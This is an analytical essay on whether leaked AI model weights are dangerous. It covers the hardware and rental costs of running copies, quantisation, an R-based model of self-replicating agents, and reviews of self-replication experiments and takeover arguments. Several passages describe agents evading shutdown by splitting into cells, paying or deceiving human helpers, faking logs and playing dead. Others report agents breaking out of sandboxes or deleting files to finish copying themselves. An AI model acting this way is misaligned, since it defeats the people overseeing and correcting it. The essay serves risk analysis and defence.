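A file on a disk does nothing by itself. Before a copied model can harm anyone, somebody has to supply electricity, hardware with enough memory, serving software that loads the weights and answers requests, a task and, for most kinds of task, a harness. People who discount the danger of copies infer that a leak is harmless until somebody assembles all of these, which few people can do for the most capable models. This inert-file argument is mainly about r in the formula above, the chance that someone runs a copy that is already outside containment.

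A copied file can't do anything by itself, as the example of the frontier model on the unplugged disk shows. How reassuring this is depends on how hard it is to get the other things the model needs to run, and on who is trying to get them.

### What grows with the size of the model

Hardware is the largest obstacle. Most large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU is fast only while the weights are in its own memory, so the operator has to split a model across several GPUs if it is too big for one. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory.

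Many recent models are mixtures of experts. For each token, a small part of the network called the router picks a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the rest stay idle. The French open-weight model Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights but uses only around 52 billion for each token, from four of its 128 experts and one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The idle experts still take up memory, because the router can only use experts that are loaded. The rental company Thunder Compute explains that the total number of weights determines how many GPUs a user needs, while the number of active weights determines how fast the model processes each token and how much computation that takes.

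How much electricity a copy uses depends on the hardware it runs on. The server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so even fourteen of them need just under 10 kilowatts, plus cooling. Many small businesses use that much, so a single running copy would be hard to spot from its power use.

The other requirements hardly grow with the size of the model. The serving program vLLM is free and handles models of very different sizes, and vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives users ready-made settings for a model with 675 billion weights. Splitting a large model across machines takes more skill than running a small one, and someone who stole a closed model would have no ready-made settings for it. Harnesses are also free. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could install copies of themselves on other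 machines. They ran the open-weight models in two open-source harnesses that they had not tuned for the purpose.

Some harms require fewer components than those listed in the argument that a copied file is inert. An agent that attacks a company needs a harness and a network connection, but someone who wants advice on making a weapon needs only a chat window, which can run on an offline machine. The hardware needed to run the model is nearly the only barrier to that kind of misuse.

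### Memory and cost

The memory that a model's weights take up is a simple product:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing the result by the memory of one GPU and rounding up gives the smallest number of GPUs that can hold the weights.

The largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has about 122 billion weights. Its files take up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight. Two H100 GPUs have 160 GB of memory, which leaves about 41 GB for the text the model is working on. The researchers estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, running the model continuously for a year would cost about $44,000 to $70,000.

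Prices in October 2026 were broadly in line with that range. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 per GPU-hour from an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 from advertised rates, so two H100s would cost about $5.50 to $7 an hour. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour that month, or $9 for two, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

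Mistral Large 4 is much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* puts its total at 1.05 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 1,050 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least fourteen. In practice an operator would probably use sixteen, because GPU servers usually hold eight each and the model also needs working memory. Eight of NVIDIA's newer H200s, with 141 GB each, could barely hold the same weights.

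The table lists the cost of renting GPUs for these models and for a smaller one that Air and colleagues ran on a single A100, an older GPU. The four-day and one-year costs are calculated from the hourly prices. The row for fourteen H100s uses the two October prices from EconoTimes.

| Model | GPUs | Rent per hour | Four days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $96–192 | $8,760–17,520 |
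| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100 | $5–8 | $480–768 | $43,800–70,080 |
| 1.05 trillion weights at 8 bits | 14 H100 | $38–49 | $3,700–4,700 | $336,000–433,000 |

Many uses of a copied model would cost less than the annual figures suggest because they don't require running it for a year. The attack on a government in the Asia-Pacific region lasted four days. Nobody has published what hardware it used, but four days on fourteen H100s would cost less than $5,000. Since one copy can serve many instances, the cost per agent is lower still. The annual figures matter more for continuous use, such as by a criminal selling access to a model or by a model trying to keep itself running.

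### Storing each weight in fewer bits

An operator who lacks the memory for a model can shrink it by quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits sixteen. In a simple 4-bit scheme, software takes a small block of weights, finds the range they cover and rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced levels. If the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. The software also stores the scale for each block so it can turn the levels back into approximate weights when the model runs.

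NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* shows how the number of bits per weight affects the hardware needed to run Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights. At 16 bits, the model needs several machines because its weights take up 1,350 GB, more than eight H200s can hold. At 8 bits, the weights take up 675 GB and fit on one machine with H200 or B200 GPUs, but they are slightly too large for eight H100s. At 4 bits, they take up about 338 GB and fit on one machine with older H100s or A100s.

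Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the sizes of compressed versions of the newer model, including some that the company Unsloth compressed much further than Mistral did. These files are larger than the formula predicts because quantised files also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive weights at higher precision.

| Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Size of published files | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights |
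|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | | 27 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | | 14 |
| 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB | 8 |
| 2 | 263 GB | 302–378 GB | 4–5 |
| 1 | 131 GB | 233 GB | 3 |

The last column uses the published size where there is one. Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 GPUs to run the 4-bit version. At Nebius's October price of $8.50 an hour for a B200, four would cost $34 an hour, or about $298,000 for a full year. The 2-bit and 1-bit files would fit in the memory of a Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB. The model may therefore run without a data centre, though more slowly and perhaps less well.

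How much worse a copy performs depends on how far somebody has compressed it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the developer's notes on its own 4-bit version of the older model, reports performance similar to the 8-bit version, except for a small loss on image tasks and a drop when the model works with more than about 64,000 tokens of text at once. That drop may matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, since an agent on a long task accumulates commands, results and notes. A harness that summarises old material could avoid some of the problem. Lautier found no public measurement of the loss for the 1-bit and 2-bit files of Mistral Large 4. A copy on a desktop may lack some of the original's skill, but it may still have the skill that made the original dangerous.

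Quantisation also means that a copy's hardware needs can fall after it leaks. When somebody invents a better compression method, the holder of an old file can apply it, and the developer cannot stop this.

### Scarce hardware that somebody is watching

A more ambitious version of the inert-file argument, from August 2026, concerns models that escape and try to run themselves. It begins with the scarcity of hardware that suits frontier models. The leading AI companies and their suppliers control a growing share of that hardware. It is so valuable that its owners have good reason to guard it, whereas ordinary botnets are made up of neglected office computers and home routers. If a model openly took over a data centre, the owners would notice and turn off, reset and restart the machines. A stealthier model might take 1% of a data centre's capacity and falsify the monitoring, but hiding would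 limit what it could do.

The argument also holds that a newly escaped model would have far less computing power for improving itself than the companies have for training its successors, and that equally capable models would be widespread, many of them working for defenders. Its proponent expects rogue agents never to hold more than about 1% of the computing power used to run AI models, and not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

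This is a good argument against the idea that an escaped model could quietly overtake its makers. It is less reassuring about a copy that does harm with the skills it already has. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, 1% is 100 GPUs, enough to run seven copies of the trillion-weight model at fourteen GPUs each. Whether such copies could multiply faster than people shut them down is a separate question.

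The argument also assumes that valuable hardware is well guarded, but the record is mixed. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that machine learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, because companies were rushing to market and hardly anybody audited the low-level software on GPUs. He also described the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which intruders went undetected for about 14 months in organisations that included Microsoft and a cybersecurity firm. A program that occupies expensive chips is easier to notice than spies copying email, but Air and colleagues point out that large file transfers and new model servers are routine in AI data centres, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to overlook there than in an ordinary office.

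The proponent concedes that companies set up much of their training hardware negligently in early 2026, and blames the July break-in on that negligence. The break-in supports both sides, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents, as the proponent predicts, but only after they had hacked another company. The proponent considers the negligence easy to fix. Even if it is, the argument covers only what well-run companies could achieve, and a model needs just one data centre that is badly run.

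He also concedes that smaller models can run on ordinary machines, and expects some to spread as worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Many of these models can run on a good graphics card or a recent Mac, and the smallest can run on a phone. The 27 billion weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits each, by the formula above. In his view such models would do limited damage, because defenders using frontier models would already have found and repaired the flaws that a weaker model could exploit. That may become true of well-maintained systems, but it is less convincing for a hospital or a small manufacturer that leaves known flaws unrepaired for months, because a model could exploit those flaws without discovering anything new.

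For now, a shortage of suitable machines limits models that try to install themselves on other people's hardware. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and contain a flaw the model can exploit. Few internet-facing servers have such GPUs. The researchers add that these barriers "are not fixed", because capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are installing GPUs.

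### Who already has the hardware, and who can wait

A thief may already own the hardware. A state that can steal a frontier model is also likely to have data centres, electricity and engineers, so r could be close to 1 for the thieves who matter most, even if very few people in the world could run the file. These thieves would have no reason to hijack other people's machines, so no outside owner could notice the copy and switch it off.

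Renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026. Rents for H100s rose 35% after January and those for H200s 160%, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. This may be a temporary shortage, but people who argue that cheaper computing will make today's $400,000 barrier much lower are relying on a forecast rather than on current prices. High rents also give a criminal a stronger reason to run a copy on stolen accounts that somebody else pays for.

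There is better evidence that small models are improving. In the October tests that Tom's Hardware describes, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights, scored 42 on a general index, against 38 for the preview version of Mistral Large 4, which is more than three times its size. A Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights scored 36. On the same testers' cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3-Flash and the Mistral preview tied at 50. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash's weights would take up about 160 GB, so three H100s would be enough. Such progress reduces the hardware needed for a given level of skill, even as GPU prices rise. It doesn't help someone who has an old copy of a large model, because that file stays the same size unless they compress it or use it to train a smaller model.

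The holder of a large copy can instead keep it until running it becomes practical. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and costs almost nothing to store. Suppose, as an invented example, that a holder who has not yet run the file has a 10% chance each year of finding the means and a reason to do so. The chance that the file is still unused after ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that someone has run it by then is about 65%. An estimate of r that covers only the first year would miss most of the risk.

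Delay still helps, because defenders can use the time to repair software. A model that could break into most companies in 2026 may be able to break into few in 2031, so a long enough delay could remove most of the danger from hacking. Delay helps less where the defence takes years to build, as Amodei fears for biology, or where the harm doesn't depend on an unrepaired flaw, as with fraud against people who are easy to deceive.

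How hard it is to run a copy depends on who has it, so the inert-file argument doesn't show that copies are safe. The barriers are high today for a frontier model that has to find its own hardware. They are lower for a criminal who can spend a few thousand dollars renting hardware, provided that the cloud company doesn't ask what he is running, and they barely exist for a state with its own data centres. The developer who lost the weights also has to rely on others to stop a copy from running. A cloud company that recognises a stolen model can close the customer's account, and a data centre's owner can cut the power.

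## Whether running copies could multiply faster than they are shut down

A cloud company that closes an account stops one running copy, but this achieves little if that copy has already started two more on other people's machines. Whether shutdown works depends on how fast copies multiply and how fast people find and remove them.

Developers took this possibility seriously before anyone had seen it happen. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the threat models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. All three list self-replication as a core capability of dangerously independent AI, along with self-improvement and the ability to acquire resources.

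### From one loose copy to many

In November 2024 Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published METR's rogue replication model, which follows a population of AI agents through five stages: an AI gets loose, obtains money and computing power, multiplies, evades shutdown and causes harm.

The first stage doesn't require an AI system with plans of its own. Somebody could download a published model, put it in a harness and tell it to make money.

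The second stage depends on whether an agent can earn more than it costs to run. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024), writing as a computer security specialist who doubts the whole scenario, lists legitimate work that an agent could do under a false name, such as freelance writing, programming and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. He thinks this work could pay for running a model but probably not for training a new one. Crime pays better, and Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. At the October 2026 rents given above, one such payment would keep 11 to 14 copies of a trillion-weight model running for a year.

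An invented example shows how narrow the margin between growth and decline can be for a smaller model. Suppose each copy rents one A100 for $36 a day and earns $60, which leaves $24. If starting another copy means paying a week's rent in advance, or $252, each copy can afford a new one every ten and a half days. The population then slowly shrinks if cloud companies close a copy's account after ten days on average, and slowly grows if they take twelve.

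*The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone agent could not earn the $60. Once AI labour is common, any firm can start a new worker for less than the agent needs to keep running. Cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would fill the criminal market in the same way. This is plausible for freelance writing, where customers choose the cheapest supplier. It is less convincing for ransomware, because a victim has to deal with whoever has locked its files.

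An agent with money would still have to find someone to sell it computing power. In a debate in May 2024, a critic of the scenario argued that paying for computing power is easier to stop than the crimes that bring in the money, and that a larger workforce of agents is easier to detect. One of METR's three authors answered that agents could get GPUs fairly easily, since many suppliers hardly checked who was buying or renting them. He said agents could also recruit people to buy GPUs in shops or set up sham start-ups. To evade shutdown, they could split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate suppliers and security, so that finding one cell would not lead the police to the others. He compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate even at great expense.

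METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but gave the threat lower priority than others. The same author's remarks from May suggest a reason. He did not expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and he did not think the skills needed for survival would be enough to cause significant damage. To do that, the agents would need further capabilities, many more resources, or a position that people had already given them, for instance in the armed forces.

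METR has since assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Such agents would run on the company's own hardware, so the company could switch them off once it found them.

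### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one patient infects. For AI models, R can stand for the average number of new running copies that one running copy creates before somebody shuts it down. If R is above 1 the population tends to grow, and if R is below 1 it dies out. A simple version, which like the formula for expected harm is only an illustration, is:

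R = attempts per day × success rate × days before removal

Suppose a copy makes 5 attempts a day to copy itself, 6% of them succeed, and it runs for 10 days before somebody removes it. On average, it then produces R = 5 × 0.06 × 10 = 3 new copies. At that rate, one copy leads to three, those lead to nine, and the fifth generation has 243. Growth is likely but not certain, because the first copy has a 0.94^50 chance, or about 4.5%, of failing in all 50 attempts.

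Two of these inputs have some basis in evidence. Air and colleagues measured a success rate of 6% when each new copy had to launch the next attack itself, though their targets were deliberately easy. They also cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for an enterprise to detect an intrusion at ten days. The figure of five attempts a day is a guess, but probably not a high one, since each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

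The calculation assumes that every target is suitable, which was true in the experiments because the researchers supplied the targets. Outside the laboratory, most machines lack a GPU that could run the model, and many have no flaw it could exploit. If only one target in a hundred is suitable, R falls to 0.03. A thousand copies would then create about thirty more, those thirty would create about one, and the population would die out.

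The table shows how R responds to other changes. All the inputs are invented except the two just described.

| Case | Attempts per day | Success rate on suitable targets | Share of targets suitable | Days before removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target suitable | 5 | 6% | 100% | 10 | 3 |
| Same, with faster removal | 5 | 6% | 100% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Few suitable targets | 5 | 6% | 1% | 10 | 0.03 |
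| Few suitable targets, better hacker | 5 | 60% | 1% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Few suitable targets, better hacker, many more attempts | 200 | 60% | 1% | 10 | 12 |

A model that became ten times better at hacking would still die out if it wasted 99 of every hundred attempts on unsuitable machines. A copy that could scan thousands of addresses with little computation and save its five attempts for the promising ones would do nearly as well as in the first row. Air and colleagues gave their agents the target's address, so their results don't show how well a model could find suitable machines.

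#### What each factor depends on

The success rate depends mostly on the model's capability, because it has to find a flaw, exploit it and install a large amount of software without help. Defenders lower the rate by repairing flaws. The number of attempts depends more on access, such as how many machines a copy can reach and how fast its connection is.

Whether a machine is a suitable target depends on its hardware, how exposed its owner has left it, the size of the model, and the design of the harness. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model that needs only one GPU and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the weights there. On a machine without one, it ran only the harness, which sent queries to an infected machine that had the weights.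 An office computer or an internet-connected camera can't run the model in this design, but the worm can use it to reach a server that can.

The number of infected machines can be much larger than the number of running copies of the weights. Defenders who remove a copy may stop all the machines that depend on it, unless those machines can switch to another copy.

The number of days before removal depends mainly on defenders, though a model that hides well can extend it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools for covering its tracks, so the experiment provides little evidence about this number. Mandiant's median of ten days may be too long for a program that occupies expensive GPUs, because somebody is likely to notice that they are in use. It may also be too short, because R depends on the average, and the median doesn't reflect how long the worst cases last. If defenders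 clean nine machines in ten after two days and overlook the tenth for 200, the median is two days but the average is 21.8. At 0.3 new copies a day, R is then about 6.5, rather than the 0.6 that the median would give, and nearly all the growth comes from the overlooked machine.

Attempts also aren't independent of one another. In a passage from their paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), Guan and colleagues explain that when a machine resists one copy of the worm, other copies try again with new reasoning. If each try had an independent 6% chance of success, twelve tries would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. But retrying helps only when failure is a matter of luck. If the machine has no flaw that the model can exploit, every try will fail. Because the copies have the same weights, a defence that reliably defeats one of them is likely to defeat them all.

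#### The ceiling

Even with R well above 1, growth stops when the copies run out of machines. As copies occupy more of the suitable machines, more of their attempts land on machines that they already hold. To a first approximation:

effective R = R × share of suitable machines still free

If R starts at 3, the effective value reaches 1 when a third of the suitable machines are free. If the world had 30,000 such machines (an invented figure), the population would level off at about 20,000. It would stay there only if cleaned machines could be infected again. If defenders repair each machine as they clean it, the supply of suitable machines shrinks and the population eventually dies out.

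Better hacking raises this ceiling only by making more existing machines suitable. The ceiling also rises when owners install more GPUs or developers fit the same skill into smaller models. Agents that rent machines avoid this ceiling, but they are limited by how much money they can earn.

An R below 1 doesn't rule out harm if people keep starting new copies. Suppose a criminal launches 20 a day, each lasting ten days, with R at 0.03. About 206 copies will then be running at any time, nearly all of them launched by the criminal rather than by other copies. Ordinary cybercrime works much like this, and an investigator can end it by arresting the criminal.

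### Why internet worms became less common

Computer worms have multiplied without human help for decades. Rohlf recalls that in the early days of the internet they could reach a double-digit percentage of connected machines within hours. Large outbreaks were common until the 2010s and then became rarer, although they remained technically possible.

Several of the changes he cites lowered the success rate of attacks. Operating systems began to place programs at random locations in memory, which makes many flaws harder to exploit. Owners installed fixes sooner, and machines on the internet became less alike, so a single attack worked on fewer of them. Defenders also shortened the time before removal by getting better at detecting outbreaks and by organising to redirect a worm's traffic to servers they controlled.

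Attackers also came to have less reason to write worms. A flaw that a worm could exploit became more valuable to spies and criminals who used it quietly, because a worm reveals itself by repeating the same conspicuous actions. A replicating agent would face the same trade-off. Each attempt might produce another copy, but it might also alert someone who then removes the copy that made the attempt.

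Rohlf's main technical objection is that an agent can't study a remote target closely enough to find a new flaw in it. He considered a sandbox break-out more realistic, because an agent has direct access to the sandbox around it. In October 2024 he wrote that no existing model was skilled enough at real-time exploitation to replicate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, which supports his concern about sandboxes, but they also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, so his assessment of models' skill is now out of date.

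The worm built by Guan and colleagues also weakens the argument from history. Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so repairing those flaws stopped them. The new worm works out an attack for each machine it meets, so the variety of machines on the internet offers less protection. It also exploited three flaws made public in 2026, after the model's training ended, using the published warnings about them. But the researchers had put known flaws on every machine in the network. A well-maintained machine would have been much harder to infect, and repairing flaws quickly would still be one of the best defences.

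The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 spread quickly even though a patch for the flaw they both used had been available for months. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Rohlf expects AI to help defenders a good deal and attackers only slightly, because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws in their own systems. He concedes that the threat of arrest, which deters some human criminals, does not deter a program, and this weakens his case slightly. He concludes that governments rely too heavily on deterrence and should make cybercrime less profitable.

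### Replication as a point of no return

The people most worried about replication believe that a large enough population of copies would be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "point of no return" after which people could never restore their oversight. A fuller version of the argument, from May 2024, begins with a model that can earn enough to pay for its own computing power, and whose weights are already circulating as a torrent that nobody can delete. Each copy that earns more than it costs can pay for others, so the population grows until it levels off.

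If copies multiplied faster than they were shut down, getting rid of the model would be very difficult. Switching off the internet would stop the food deliveries that cities depend on. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because a single copy lying dormant on a private computer could start the spread again, as could anyone who downloaded the model and ran it.

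The proponent also argued that natural selection would favour copies that hide better or earn more, because they last longer and leave more successors. Over time this would favour self-preservation, including tricks such as playing dead during a clean-up, and eventually taking power from people. He thought the first replicating agents would probably be stupid enough for people to stop. Once agents could adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, he put the chance of an irreversible slide into loss of control at 60%. He guessed that this might be six months to five years away. He wanted a treaty against the spread of such models.

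#### A surviving file and a surviving population

The argument is right about the file, since nobody can verify that every copy of a published model is gone. But that doesn't make the running population permanent. If defenders have repaired enough machines to push R below 1, a copy started on somebody's laptop a year later will face the same repaired machines, and its descendants will die out too. The surviving file becomes dangerous again only if something raises R, such as a newly discovered flaw or a better harness. Defenders would have to keep up their work indefinitely, which is a burden but much less serious than losing control of the world.

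Natural selection also needs variation, which exact copies of a file lack. Differences could arise if agents retrained themselves or edited their instructions and notes, and any that helped them survive would spread. A critic pointed out that such evolution is far slower than deliberate design. The proponent agreed and said he expected most of the improvement to come from the open-source community, which would keep finding ways to compress models and run them on ordinary hardware. On that account, the danger depends more on what people choose to build than on how the copies change themselves.

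#### The reply from competition

The critic doubted that replication in the wild was much of a threat for models around or slightly above human level. Such agents would operate on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power. If they became rich enough to buy a lot more, they would have to deceive the police and anyone else who notices large sums of money. Meanwhile, companies would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them for highly sensitive work such as AI research. If those models were untrustworthy, they would have better opportunities to do harm than an escaped copy running on rented GPUs.

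He made an exception for superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. It could meet all these demands, and he thought its replication would be terrible. So the two sides agree that the danger rises steeply with capability, but disagree mainly about whether it is already serious for models of roughly human skill.

The critic also thought that people had misunderstood why researchers test for replication. In the critic's view, researchers had introduced the test mainly as a benchmark, since replication is a concrete task that is easier to measure than the dangers it roughly tracks. Another participant considered the test useful as a bound, because a model that can't survive on its own probably can't do much worse things on its own either. On this view, it is reassuring if a model can't replicate, but a model that can replicate doesn't show that catastrophe is near.

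Two of the answers to the critic deserve weight. Agents that are good at hacking might steal the laboratories' progress instead of having to match it. The laboratories might also slow down if governments agreed to pause AI development because it had become too dangerous. Agents in the wild wouldn't be bound by the pause and could begin to catch up. The critic replied that a world able to enforce a pause could also throttle rogue agents. He compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far worse. The participant who had raised the possibility of a pause accepted much of this, but still thought that powerful agents in the wild might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work.

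Like the argument from scarce hardware, the critic's reply does little to ease fears of prolonged criminal damage. A worm could fall behind AI research and still cause damage, as long as it kept pace with the people who maintain the machines it attacks.

### Numbers as a form of capability

Most of these arguments treat multiplication as a way for a model to survive, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that numbers alone could make a model of ordinary human skill overwhelmingly powerful. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets aside why AI systems might turn against people and asks whether they could win if they did.

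He imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Once training is over, the developer can use the same hardware to run the system many times over. The number that can run for a year is:

N = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one for a year

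If training takes 10^30 calculations and running one system takes 10^14 a second, both round figures for illustration, then one system needs about 3.15 × 10^21 calculations a year. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 320 million systems for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which he compares with the American armed forces, less than a hundredth of that size, and with the world's working-age population, of which the systems would equal 5–10%. The systems could then earn money to pay for more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

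Karnofsky calls these systems copies, but in the terms used here they are instances. Hundreds of millions of them could run from a much smaller number of weights files, and none of those files would have to leave the developer's buildings. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he says the number of instances is limited by the world's computer hardware, which might one day run tens or hundreds of billions of them.

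The estimate depends heavily on running costs. Many recent models reason at length before answering, which makes each task more expensive. A critic noted that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 a task in its most expensive setting, and that Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first human-level system had similar costs. If running one system took a thousand times the computing power assumed in the illustration, N would be 320,000, about the workforce of one very large company. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but doesn't regard huge numbers of copies as critical to that conclusion. A smaller group in the right positions might be enough.

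Having more copies also helps more with some tasks than with others. A hundred million competent programmers can check a great deal of software for flaws, but they can't necessarily solve a problem that requires an insight none of them is capable of. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots.

Karnofsky's argument complicates the claim that a copy is dangerous regardless of capability. Tests usually measure what one instance, or a small team of them, can do. If a million instances working together can do things that one can't, these tests understate what the holder of the weights could do. The h in the formula for expected harm therefore has to reflect the number of instances that the holder can run. At fourteen H100s per copy of the trillion-weight model, a state with 100,000 H100s could run about 7,000 copies from the same file, each serving many instances.

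This still doesn't justify the strong reading, because running more copies only multiplies a skill the model already has. A hundred million instances of the nursery-rhyme model would just produce a lot of nursery rhymes. The holder also needs hardware to run many copies, and hardware is a form of access. The argument counts more against the view that, because a single instance is no more capable than an ordinary employee, a leak would matter about as much as one employee changing jobs.

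Karnofsky discusses switching off the servers, the obvious remedy. He accepts that this would hinder hostile systems, because people could attack the few places where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore need property of their own that was safe from shutdown, perhaps rented in the names of human allies whom they had paid, deceived or threatened. Alternatively, they could stay where they were and fake their activity logs so that the developer believed they were still working for it, in which case they would need no copies outside the developer's buildings.

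## Experiments in which models copied themselves

Most arguments about multiplying copies assume that a model can copy itself. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, and models' success rates have ranged from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on what the researchers gave the agent in advance. Without help, a model would have to obtain its own weights, gain access to another machine with suitable hardware, move the files, start both the model and its harness there, and keep the copy running. In every experiment below, the researchers did some of this work themselves.

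### Testing the steps one at a time

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, separately measures the skills a model would need to copy itself. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping a copy running outside human control. In one family, an agent has to sign up for a cloud account, and in another, it has to get a set of weights past security measures of varying strength. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

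The best of the seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. This standard is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it (1 − 0.93^10 is about 52%). Air and colleagues identify the model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, so the scores are out of date.

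Models were good at renting computing power through suppliers' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They all failed a simple identity check that required a selfie and a matching forged identity card, though AISI expected that newer image generators would soon let them pass. They also struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

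AISI concludes from these tests that a model probably can't replicate on its own if it can't do all the component tasks, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. For example, if replication takes four steps in a row and a model completes each one 70% of the time, it completes all four only about 24% of the time (0.7^4).

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and AISI says it saw the improvement only in controlled environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at that time, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

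### Copying with the login supplied

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes a test of the whole process except breaking in. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told agents running on 32 models to replicate themselves. The prompt included the address of a login service and a valid name and password. When an agent logged in, the service started a new container with a GPU. A container is a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate machine, though in this test it ran on the same physical server.

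The agent could read a folder containing its own weights, its harness and a script for starting the model. It got no step-by-step instructions, and the researchers had removed some entries from the list of required software so that it would have to notice what was missing. They allowed up to two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the smaller ones. A trial succeeded if the new copy was running independently and replied when a researcher greeted it.

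Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported a success rate of over 50% for two models. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results show how early the ability appeared but are a poor guide to what current models can do.

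Each model had only ten trials, so some of the 21 failures may have been bad luck. A model with a 25% chance of success in each trial has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of failing all ten.

In additional tests with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the researchers filled the target's disk or occupied the network ports that the copy needed. The agent then deleted files on the target or shut down the programs that were in its way. Nobody had asked it to do either, but both were ways to finish its task.

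The results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models on similar tasks and concluded that they posed little risk of replicating. Pan and colleagues think the companies' harnesses failed to bring out the models' abilities, and complain that the companies published too little detail for anyone to check. They may be right, but the tasks also differed. The start-up script and the available GPU made the Fudan task easier, and the companies' tests included other obstacles, such as setting up a cryptocurrency wallet.

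### Breaking in before copying

In their 2026 experiments, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research did not give the agent a login to the target machines. Each machine ran a small web application with one planted flaw, and an agent that exploited the flaw could find a login for the machine itself. The agent then had to copy the weights and harness across, install the serving software and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

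The researchers prompted the agent to do all this, named the target, and switched off the harness's requests for human approval. With the open-weight models, the agent that broke in started a second agent to do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of space in its context window.

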